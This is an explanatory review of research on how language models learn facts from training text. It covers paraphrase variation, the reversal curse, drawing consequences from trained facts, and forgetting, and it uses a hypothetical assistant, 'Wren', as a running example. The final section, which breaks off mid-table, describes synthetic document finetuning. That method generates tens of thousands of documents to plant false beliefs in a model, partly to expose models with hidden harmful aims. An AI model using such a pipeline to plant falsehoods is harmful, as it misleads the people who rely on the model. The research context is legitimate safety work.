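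In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two ordinary pretrained models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. They followed the original design but tested with five differently worded questions about each attribute. They trained for the same number of steps whether each biography had one version or three.

| Model | Versions per person | Before question training | After question training |
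|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion weights | 1 | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion weights | 3 | 24.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1 | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 3 | 54.3% | 94.2% |

Llama 2 answered nine out of ten questions after seeing one biography per person in one fixed order, while the small models had answered one in ten. Paraphrases still helped, but they added only 2 to 5 points once the models had trained on questions. The Llama 2 experiment used a hundred times fewer people than the original, which may explain part of the difference.

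Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, used 10,000 invented people and newer models with 2.8 to 4 billion weights. Their results look more like the original ones. Each person had one biography with a fixed order. The models could complete the biographies and answer the questions they had trained on, but they scored at least 38 points lower on questions about other people than models trained on biographies and questions together.

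Zhang and colleagues also examined which words the models relied on. For a person's occupation, a classifier that received only the name and the phrase leading into the occupation did less than half as well (47.8%) as one that received the whole preceding biography. Pretrained models, too, can therefore come to depend on the earlier sentences. The researchers also correct the original account, finding that the name alone was not enough to recover the occupation. The words that express the relation, such as "was involved in work as", mattered as well, so a fact seems to be stored under a name together with a kind of question about it.

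Repetition also helps pretrained models more than it helped the small models, which could recite the biographies almost perfectly after 1,350 passes but could answer almost no questions about them. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on new documents, its accuracy on questions kept rising as it came closer to reciting the documents perfectly, though it also forgot some of what it had known before.

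Variation other than rewording can also help. Zhu and colleagues kept a single biography per person and changed only its formatting, such as by adding quotation marks, indentation or extra spaces. Before any training on questions, this raised Qwen 2's score from 7.1% to 24.3%, almost exactly what three paraphrases achieved. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) leaves the text unchanged and instead perturbs the network's internal representation of it during training. On three sets of questions, this worked about as well as finetuning on paraphrases, or better. Both results fit the idea that variation helps by making the exact sequence of words an unreliable cue, and they are hard to explain if the benefit comes from the extra content of a paraphrase. In ordinary finetuning, scores also rose with the number of paraphrases, although the pretraining comparison by Lee and colleagues is less favorable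 to paraphrasing.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important texts before pretraining, using a small model that does not need to know the facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a large model for Yandex's assistant Alice, describes mixed results from doing this with real documents. Models trained on rewritten medical articles scored substantially higher than those trained on the originals, and the result depended on which model did the rewriting. For legal texts, "script-generated rewrites" brought no consistent improvement, and the developers dropped them.

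The same report contains a real case of a model learning the form of a text along with its content. Many of the synthetic answers about people's ages also gave their dates of birth and death. When the prompt included an example with a birth year, such as Pushkin's, the model answered questions about other dead writers' ages with their birth years. After the developers varied the wording and context of the training answers, they no longer saw this error in the examples they tested.

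## The reversal curse: statements learned in one direction only

Varied biographies let a model link each invented person's name to their employer, so it could produce "Meta Platforms" when given "Anya Briar Forger". But every biography began with the name. Someone may instead know the employer, university and birth date and want to find the person.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models that have learned a fact in only one order fail to recall it in the other. If a model's training text contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" but never puts the description before the name, the model may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?"

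### Thirty celebrities in each order

The researchers used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and randomly divided the pairs into three groups of 30. The name always came first in one group, and the description always came first in another. They presented the third group in both orders, in separate documents, to hint to the model that such facts can be reversed.

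For each order in which a fact appeared, the training data included 30 paraphrases that kept that order. One paraphrase about Daphne begins "Daphne Barrington, known far and wide for being the acclaimed director". The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on these 3,600 short documents and tested it with new wordings. The table shows how often the 175-billion-weight model gave the exact answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
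|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a model is less likely to match a whole description word for word than a name. The zeros are harder to attribute to scoring, because when the researchers gave the model Daphne's description, it assigned her name no more probability than a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes.

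Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero for models from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Training on more text did not help either. With 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, 40,000 documents in all, the smallest model answered 99.9% of questions about the description-first facts in the trained order and none in reverse. Models had learned from the chatbot descriptions only when those were paraphrased, but paraphrases that keep the two terms in the same order do not teach the reverse.

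Training on some facts in both orders also did not help the model reverse facts that it had seen in only one order. In the biographies, by contrast, varied text about celebrities improved the model's answers about people who were described only once in its training text.

The same models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty is not with the logic. When the prompt contained "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", followed by a question about who the director was, every size of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100%.

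### Which tokens the loss covers

Let A be the name and B the description. The loss on a sentence that puts A first is

L = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

When a text gives a name A before a description B, training makes the name more likely at the start of a text and the description more likely after the name. Answering a reversed question requires p(A | B), which is not in the training objective. Paraphrases that keep the same order only add terms of the form p(B | A), so adding more of them does not train p(A | B).

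In probability theory the two directions are not independent, because

p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

If a model's probabilities were consistent, p(A | B) could be calculated from p(A, B) and p(B). But a neural network computes each of these probabilities separately, from whatever text it has been given, and next-token training doesn't make them agree. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse as one case of this more general problem. The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! different orders, each of which gives a valid factorization of the text's probability, but ordinary training uses only the left-to-right order.

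Berglund and colleagues give a similar explanation, calling the weight update "myopic". An update on Daphne's sentence may store the film under her name, because that improves the prediction of the film. Storing her name under the film would be just as sensible but would not lower the loss on that sentence.

Independent evidence came from influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much adding one text to the training data would change the probability of a chosen completion. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues looked for the training texts that most raised the probability of "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". In those texts, a phrase like "first President" consistently came before Washington's name.

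The researchers wrote test sentences about an invented republic, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewordings that ended with the name influenced the model's prediction of the name strongly, and much more than sentences that began with it. When they deleted the part about the presidency from a name-first sentence, its influence did not change, so that influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

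The effect also appeared in translation. When a prompt asked for an English-to-Mandarin translation, training texts with the English first had far more influence than the same texts with the Mandarin first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order reduced influence by a factor of ten or more, although in the one pair they show, it fell by about a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. A text with only the Mandarin had an influence of 0.020.

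They propose that the network's lower layers process the words a model has already read, while the top layers predict the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" therefore changes how the lower layers represent him, but producing his name as an answer depends on the top layers. They caution that influence functions only approximate small changes around the final weights and could miss a slower kind of learning.

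### Searching the biographies backwards

In a companion paper to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used the same invented people and the same split between training and testing, but asked for the person's name instead of an attribute. The easiest question gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero on every kind of question, even with larger models or fifty times as much data.

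The model failed to learn the reverse direction even from the richest training set, which had five reworded biographies per person, with shuffled sentences and the full name at the start of each sentence. In these biographies, the name follows some attributes from the second sentence on, but presumably this teaches nothing about the reverse because the model can copy the name from the first sentence.

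Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the *first* mention of the name. These biographies started with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and first gave the name in the second sentence, in the third or at the end.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness on real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could find the previous verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This worked because web pages put verse numbers both before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents, as well as rewriting them in reverse.

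### Remedies that show the model the other order

The simplest remedy is to add the reversed statements to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to list what follows from each training sentence alone. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it should derive "zax are shorter than trillips". Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on the reversed celebrity questions after plain finetuning, and almost perfectly when the training data included these rephrasings and reversals. Because the added text contains the tested direction, the improvement is not a sign that the model reasons better from stored facts.

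Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated the reversal without a language model. They trained on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept whole. The reversed version of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with his mother's name, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and ends with "born was Cruise". Training on both versions raised recall of the full name from 0% to 99% on the invented biographies when the question gave all six attributes.

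The reversal had to keep names whole. When the researchers reversed every word, the model learned "Forger Briar Anya" and could give surnames but not full names. Even with reversal, recall from a birth date alone stayed near zero. When the researchers pretrained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text, reversal raised its accuracy only from 0.9% to 3.6% when it had to name a celebrity given a parent.

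Other researchers changed what the model has to predict. Kitouni and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained a model to restore them from the rest. On a simple task of matching keys to values, this gave 100% accuracy in both directions, while ordinary training gave 100% forward and 0% backward. Hiding a fixed share, as Google's BERT does, gave about 20% in both directions, partly because a name can be longer than the hidden stretch. The gain was small on questions about Wikipedia articles, where 7.9% of backward answers were correct, compared with 4.3% for ordinary training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GLM, a model whose pretraining involves filling in blanks, answered about 80% of the reversed questions for one set of celebrities, while Llama answered none.

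### The binding account, and a remedy without reversed text

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why a model cannot learn the general rule for reversing a fact, such as inferring from "Tom's wife is Mary" that Mary's husband is Tom. Pretraining text contains many facts stated in both directions, more than enough to show the rule. Wang and Sun trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on many such pairs and tested them on facts that had appeared in only one direction.

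The networks learned to reverse statements when each person was a single fixed symbol, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first. When each person had a two-token name, as in ordinary text, accuracy was 0.0%. Wang and Sun conclude that the network fails to connect two representations of the same person, one formed when it reads the name and the other when it is about to produce it. This fits the layer explanation from the influence study. Wang and Sun also found that names with shared tokens interfere with each other during learning. A redesigned network that predicts the representation of a person instead of the words did learn to reverse, but they had to specify where in the network those representations are.

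Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data, without changing the network or including reversed facts. A pretrained model with one billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

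The proof is for a one-layer network, but a two-by-two matrix illustrates the idea. Each row represents the person in the question, each column represents the person in the answer, and each entry is the strength of the link from the first person to the second.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob** | x | 1 |

"Alice's husband is Bob" requires the 1 at the top right, and the two identity sentences require the other 1s. No training sentence sets x, the link from Bob back to Alice. In this kind of network, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size and complexity. The norm is √5, about 2.24, with x = 0 and 2 with x = 1, so the matrix with the smallest norm includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the matrix with the smallest norm has a 1 at the top right and zeros everywhere else.

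### Newer models

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could do so 79% of the time. When they gave it the 1,573 parents it had named and asked for a child of each, it named the celebrity 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4's pretraining data is not public. Its training to protect privacy may have lowered the 33% figure, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

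The gap between direct and reverse recall has narrowed but not closed. On the questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse, and every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that models know the link in both directions but fail to recall it. A simpler reading is that the options put the right name in the prompt, so the model can use the direction it has learned and check which name leads to the description.

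Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, because a model can propose names and check each one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions. But for the invented celebrities, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that a model trained to think before answering had some success over many attempts, while its accuracy on the first attempt remained low.

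Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what a successful remedy changes inside Gemma-3 4B, a Google model. Before each full sentence, they put a copy with some words hidden, so that the model had to fill the gaps from the words on either side. This raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions from near zero to 45%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse were no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model stored the two directions separately.

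Diffusion language models, which restore hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right, also have the reversal curse, but to a lesser degree, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Lampinen and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning produced some reversal, above chance, when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of other sentences, such as one about eagles having wings.

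### Which orders Wren's documents need

The sentence "Wren admits its own mistakes" puts the name before the trait. That order suits the question "What is Wren like?" and perhaps a conversation whose system prompt is "You are Wren." But many conversations never name the assistant. In those, the model has to get from a situation, such as having given a wrong distance that the user has not noticed, to the behavior of admitting the mistake.

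The closest test is another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who finetuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. Some models learned instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others learned "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The training data had 1,100 question-and-answer pairs and included a demonstration of the right reply for 1,000 of them. On the other 100, models scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first.

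This suggests that "Wren owns up when it has made a mistake" is a weaker training sentence than "When Wren has made a mistake, it owns up", because the second follows the order of a conversation. The table extends the idea to other orders. The idea is inferred from experiments on facts and fixed answers, none of which tested a character trait.

| Order | Example | Where it should help |
|---|---|---|
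| Name, then trait | "Wren corrects its own errors unasked." | Questions about Wren |
| Trait, then name | "One assistant that corrects its own errors unasked is Wren." | Questions about which assistant has the trait |
| Situation, then behavior | "When Wren sees that it gave a wrong distance, it tells the user." | Conversations in which Wren has made an error |
| Situation, then behavior, then name | "The user had missed the wrong distance. The assistant corrected it before going on. Its name was Wren." | Conversations that do not name the assistant |

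The last kind of text has to give the name only at the end, as the reversed biographies did. The drawback is that it trains the model to associate the behavior with assistants in general. A developer who wants only Wren to behave this way, and not Heron, would need to put the name earlier.

Order within a sentence probably matters less for Wren than for Daphne Barrington, because a great deal of pretraining text already connects mistakes with people admitting them, while none connects Daphne with her film. If the model stores the two directions separately, though, a hundred sentences in one order may not make up for having none in the other.

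Mechanically reversing every sentence would also be a mistake. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that even "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". When Kitouni and colleagues tested one-way relations, a model trained on unmarked reversed copies drew the wrong conclusion 44% of the time, and adding a marker to the reversed copies removed the errors. Wren admits mistakes, but not every assistant that admits mistakes is Wren, so the second row of the table begins with "One assistant".

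## Twenty invented facts: repeating a statement and using it

Reversing a statement requires no other knowledge, but working out most of its consequences does. For example, a metal that melts when it gets cold is a poor material for a flask of liquid nitrogen, but working that out requires knowing how cold liquid nitrogen is. A language model has learned this, so it can make the inference when the prompt describes the metal. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) tested whether a model can do the same with a metal described only in its training data. This is another version of the paper by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues that compares answering from the prompt with answering from the weights.

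### One metal and five kinds of question

O'Neill used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Each of the 247 facts is one sentence about an invented thing, and most contradict what a reader would expect. In one, Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. Models from a different family than the one that wrote the facts then wrote five kinds of question about each fact, and O'Neill kept only the questions that Qwen3-4B got wrong before training.

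O'Neill compared training on the sentence itself, in two trivial framings, with training on 24 varied examples per fact. The varied examples were paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications, and contrasts with the normal behavior that the fact violates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all the facts, after 24 training steps on the repeated statement or 96 on the varied examples, with one example per step.

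| Kind of question | Example, slightly reworded | Repeated statement | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is odd about Zorvathine and temperature? | 97 | 88 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | Which phase change does Zorvathine undergo below −10 °C? | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Application | How could you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | 52 | 73 | 91 |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine flask survive liquid nitrogen? | 40 | 60 | 83 |
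| Counterfactual | Does solid Zorvathine melt or freeze when you cool it? | 23 | 50 | 75 |

Repetition did better on the two kinds of question that asked the model to state the fact, but the varied examples did better on every kind that required the model to use it.

Many of the wrong answers after repetition were true statements about Zorvathine. Asked about the flask, a model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C and stop there. O'Neill therefore graded every answer twice. The strict grade requires the conclusion that the question asks for, here that the flask would melt. The lenient grade also gives credit for a fact from which that conclusion follows. The accuracy gap is then

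gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

A large gap means the model often recites the premise but leaves out the conclusion. In a comparison on 40 of the facts, with 192 steps for each, the gap was 26 points after the repeated statement and no more than 4 after the varied examples. The gap after repetition was also 26 points in a model with 8 billion weights. When O'Neill updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the gap was 28 points after repetition and 4 after varied examples.

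### More repetition, or more ways of asking

Training longer on the repeated statement did little to help the model use the facts. The model already recalled 97% of them after 24 steps, and training for 192 steps left counterfactual accuracy between 21% and 23% and composition accuracy at about 40%.

A harder objection is that the varied examples include worked implications, so the model may have copied the habit of drawing conclusions or learned some of the conclusions. O'Neill tested this on 32 facts by training on 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts that contain no derived conclusions. The gap fell from 27.4 points with the repeated statement to 5.4. Training only on applications, counterfactuals and compositions gave scores 8.7 points lower than training on the plain recall prompts. Varied prompts therefore closed most of the gap without worked implications.

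The wording of the test question also matters. O'Neill rewrote the counterfactual questions to mention the normal case and ask what happens instead, roughly as in "Most metals melt when heated. What makes Zorvathine melt?" Accuracy after repetition rose from 23% to 99%, because the model could now answer by reciting the sentence. A tester who asked only such leading questions would not notice that a model had merely memorized its description.

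This also complicates the one attempt at replication. On a second set of 240 invented facts, the advantage of varied examples was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. O'Neill attributed this to the new questions, because about half could be answered by restating the training sentence, and found the advantage again on the questions that could not. O'Neill proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so the evidence that varied examples help models use a fact is strong for the first set and only suggestive for the second.

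In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with longer texts. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe each one as a structured list of facts and as documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They mixed this material into ordinary web text and trained Llama and Gemma base models on the mixture. Training on the lists improved question answering least, even though the lists formed a smaller set, so each was repeated more often. They warn that some of the improvement in their experiments may come from learning what the invented material is generally like rather than the individual facts.

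### Twenty facts in a row

Developers rarely need to teach a model only one fact. O'Neill trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts, with 192 steps each, and merged the LoRA matrices for each fact into the weights before starting on the next. After the twentieth, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if it had learned them from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them from varied examples. This test used strict grading and left out the counterfactual questions. The repeated statements had worked at first, since the model answered 65% of questions correctly right after learning each fact. When O'Neill reduced the training on repeated statements to 24 steps per fact, the model still answered only 6% of questions about the earlier facts correctly.

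Another experiment suggests that varied examples do not store a fact more firmly than repeating a statement does. O'Neill trained the model on one fact by either method, then on ten more facts by either method, and counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly under both methods before learning the ten. The table shows how many it still got right afterwards.

| How the model learned the earlier fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
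|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention depended almost entirely on the later training. Switching that training from repetition to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average, while the method used to teach the earlier fact made no detectable difference. Some of the loss was general damage to the model, because after ten rounds of repetition it scored 45.5 points lower than after the varied rounds even with the fact in its prompt. For a description such as Wren's, this implies that later training on repetitive documents, whatever their subject, can undo what the model learned from carefully written ones.

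After twenty rounds of repetition, 70% of the wrong answers about forgotten earlier facts contained the newest fact, attached to the wrong thing. The training had evidently taught the model to answer almost any question with the latest sentence it had been trained on.

The older sentences were still in the weights in some form. O'Neill measured this by comparing the log-probability of a statement s before the model trained on it, just after, and at the end of the sequence.

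R = (log p_end(s) − log p_before(s)) / (log p_after(s) − log p_before(s))

R is 1 if the whole gain in likelihood remains and 0 if none does. Among facts on which the model failed every question, the median R was 69% after repetition and 79% after varied examples. Statements that the model had never trained on also became somewhat more likely over the sequence, and subtracting this rise gives 57% and 67%. The median for varied examples is based on only three facts, because the model completely forgot few of the facts it learned that way.

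O'Neill concludes that forgetting destroys access to a fact but leaves the fact stored. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because O'Neill measured only the probability of the training sentence, which is essentially the reciting test. A model can retain the sentence without being able to use it, either because it lost that ability or because it never had it. When O'Neill put the statements of forgotten facts back into the prompt, the model trained on varied examples answered 77% to 80% of the questions about them. It could therefore still reason about such facts when given them, though a model that had never trained on them might do as well.

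Varied examples slowed the loss of earlier facts but did not stop it. Over one hundred facts, accuracy on the earlier ones fell to between 25% and 28% and then held steady.

### Writing the consequences out

If a model trained on a statement does not learn what follows from it, a developer can have a model derive those consequences and add them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on reversed sentences and on an invented body of knowledge. To invent the knowledge, they took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles in varied styles. They then either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the articles or put a large sample of them in its prompt, and checked whether it assigned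 the right statement a higher probability than the wrong ones.

The model did better overall with the articles in its prompt than after finetuning. The advantage was clear on reversals and on syllogisms such as "gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony". The researchers then gave a language model the whole collection and asked it to spell out everything that followed from one document in light of the rest. Adding these inferences to the training data improved finetuning, in many cases making it better than putting the articles in the prompt. It even helped with plain rewordings of trained facts.

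As with the reversed sentences, the added text may simply contain the conclusions that the model is tested on. Questions stayed hard for every method when the articles gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer everything else from that. The same difficulty arises when documents about an assistant's character mention a trait once in passing.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared different kinds of added text. Their 75 news items are short and plausible, and each comes with five multiple-choice questions. One item defines "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family wrote their own training data, 1,024 short conversations per item, by one of three methods:

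- rewording the news;
- reasoning about what it implies;
- making up questions about it, then answering them in a separate conversation with the news in the prompt.

The paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-weight model, while the implications and the questions with answers helped it a lot. In mathematics and coding, the questions with answers helped the larger models do almost as well as when the news was in the prompt. The gains were smaller in other subjects, such as world events.

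This seems to contradict O'Neill's finding that recall and paraphrase prompts were enough, but the two experiments varied different things. Park and colleagues opened their paraphrase conversations with stock requests for more information, so most of the variety was in the model's replies. O'Neill varied the prompts as well, and thinks that breadth is what matters. The tests also differed, since calculating 28 takes more steps than saying that cold melts Zorvathine. A cautious reading is that rewording helps if it changes what the model has to respond to, and that conclusions requiring calculation still need to be written out.

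The position of the conclusion in a document also matters. When Park and colleagues put the news at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer, learning almost disappeared, an effect they call contextual shadowing. With the news already in context, the model can easily predict the right answer, so the loss is low and the weights hardly change. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their data, where splitting documents into separate sentences helped once they had added inferences. A document that states Wren's trait in its first line and then illustrates it with a story may therefore teach less than the story alone.

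Another method trains the model to imitate itself. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, began with a one-sentence definition of something new and had a language model write five short continuations. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads each continuation with the definition in front of it. The other, the student, reads it without. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions at every token t after the name of the new thing:

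loss = average over t of KL( p_teacher(· | definition, x_<t) ‖ p_student(· | x_<t) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. Words that the definition does not help predict therefore produce almost no update. In a continuation about something in Bangladesh, the word "Dhaka" does produce an update, because the definition makes it easier to guess.

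The researchers tested GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, on multiple-choice inferences. After the definition "Dracula is a drama horror television series", for example, it should choose "scared" to complete "Dracula makes me". Ordinary finetuning on the definition raised accuracy from 34.1% to 57.7%, but lowered accuracy on similar questions about other things from 34.1% to 18.3%. Distillation on continuations written by GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the new things to 65.9% and lowered accuracy on the other questions by less than two points. Finetuning on both the definition and the continuations did about as well on the new things, but lowered accuracy on the other questions somewhat more.

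A second test measured perplexity on real Wikipedia sentences about new things, where lower is better. Distilling on one continuation ten times gave 25.3, while distilling on ten different continuations gave 23.5. Two different continuations were enough for most of the gain. Surprisingly, continuations borrowed from other topics worked nearly as well once the researchers had put the right name at the front. The continuations mainly provided text on which the teacher's predictions could reflect the definition, so nobody had to write out the definition's consequences.

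Newer systems write down the implications of a passage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes training on each passage along with up to 30 implications written by a model.

### Which consequences the model draws itself

O'Neill's recall-only control suggests that a model can draw a one-step consequence without help once it has practiced the fact under enough different prompts. Composition is harder. The best method that changed the weights, a form of distillation like that of Padmanabhan and colleagues, scored 70%, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

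Questions that require combining two newly trained facts are harder still. O'Neill wrote 47 such questions. With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 91% of them. After training on both, it answered 32%, although it could usually answer questions about each fact alone. When asked to state one of its trained facts, it gave the right content only 34% of the time. Letting it write down what it remembered before answering closed about a sixth of the gap between 32% and 91%.

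*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a more severe form of the same failure. The models answered questions about single facts well. On questions that chained two facts, their accuracy was high when they wrote out their reasoning but no better than chance when they didn't. Training on other chained questions and their answers did not help them answer without written reasoning. The facts had been trained as questions and answers, which may have made them easier to recall than O'Neill's. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models could retrieve new facts but struggled to reason across several of them.

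Whether a model can infer a consequence also depends on what it knew beforehand. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained models on arbitrary labels that follow a familiar relation. In an imaginary novel, for instance, every place in Europe has a crab as its emblem and every place in Asia has a zebra. The models saw the emblems of some places, without any mention of continents, and had to supply the rest. A model that has learned that Paris has the crab should give Munich the crab too.

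Across eleven models and 70 relations, success correlated with how easily a simple classifier could read the original relation (here, the continent) from the model's internal representation of the place name. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. Whether the model could state the relation when asked predicted success less well, so a model can know a fact and still fail to build on it.

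For Wren, the corresponding knowledge is which situations count as mistakes. A model probably already represents an obvious mistake, such as a wrong distance, as an error, so varied statements of the trait may be enough for the model to connect the trait to such errors. Leaving out a caveat or agreeing too readily with a user is less clearly a mistake, and the documents would probably have to describe such cases one by one. They would probably have to describe combinations of traits too. If separate documents teach that Wren admits its mistakes and that Wren never discusses another customer's order, the model may not work out what to do when its mistake was to reveal such an order. This reasoning extends results about facts to character, and O'Neill notes that nobody has tested whether trained skills fail in the same way.

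## False facts planted with 40,000 documents

Zorvathine was new to the model, so no pretraining text described it differently. A false claim about something familiar is harder to teach. Recipes commonly say to bake a cake at 350 °F (177 °C), so text claiming that professional bakers use 450 °F (232 °C) has to outweigh all of them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) planted this claim and 23 others, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they trained it on 40,000 model-written documents, then tested whether it used the claim the way it uses ordinary knowledge.

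In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes many documents that all treat a claim as true, and researchers finetune a model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed the standard version at Anthropic for safety work and describe it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. A developer might use it to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous techniques with harmless errors, or to plant a false belief that would lead a model with harmful aims to reveal those aims. They use "belief" to mean behavior consistent with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

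### From one description to 40,000 documents

The researchers start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The cake claim covers frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract as well as the oven temperature. The context also gives background, reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too many questions unanswered. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square leaves open whether a year on Earth has a different length. Documents written without answers to such questions could easily contradict each other.

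A language model then works from the context in stages:

1. It condenses the context into key facts, such as the oven temperature.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. It turns each type into several ideas. A textbook might become a chapter on ovens for apprentice pastry chefs.
4. It writes one or more documents for each idea.
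5. It criticizes and revises each document.

For their documents about the § sign, Donnelly and colleagues used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. That makes 33,000 ideas, and one to ten documents per idea accounts for the roughly 164,000 documents in their training set. Two documents from the same idea usually have more in common than two of different types, so the collection's variety depends mostly on the early stages.

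In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) vary their documents more mechanically. They cross 18 document types with six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, three lengths, and four ways of treating the fact: stating it outright, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing, or elaborating on it. This gives 1,296 combinations for each fact, of which they use about 500.

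Slocum and colleagues used documents averaging about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80 per claim. The researchers finetuned with LoRA in a single pass. They tagged each document and mixed in ordinary web text to keep the finetuned model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

### Testing the cake claim

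A model that has only memorized "450 °F" can answer a question about oven temperature. The harder tests use prompts that either don't mention the claim or include arguments against it.

| Test | Version for the cake claim |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe |
| Causal implication | Say which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs |
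| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment |
| Warning | Answer after being told that the last finetuning contained something false |
| Critique | Find what is wrong in a text that agrees with the claim |
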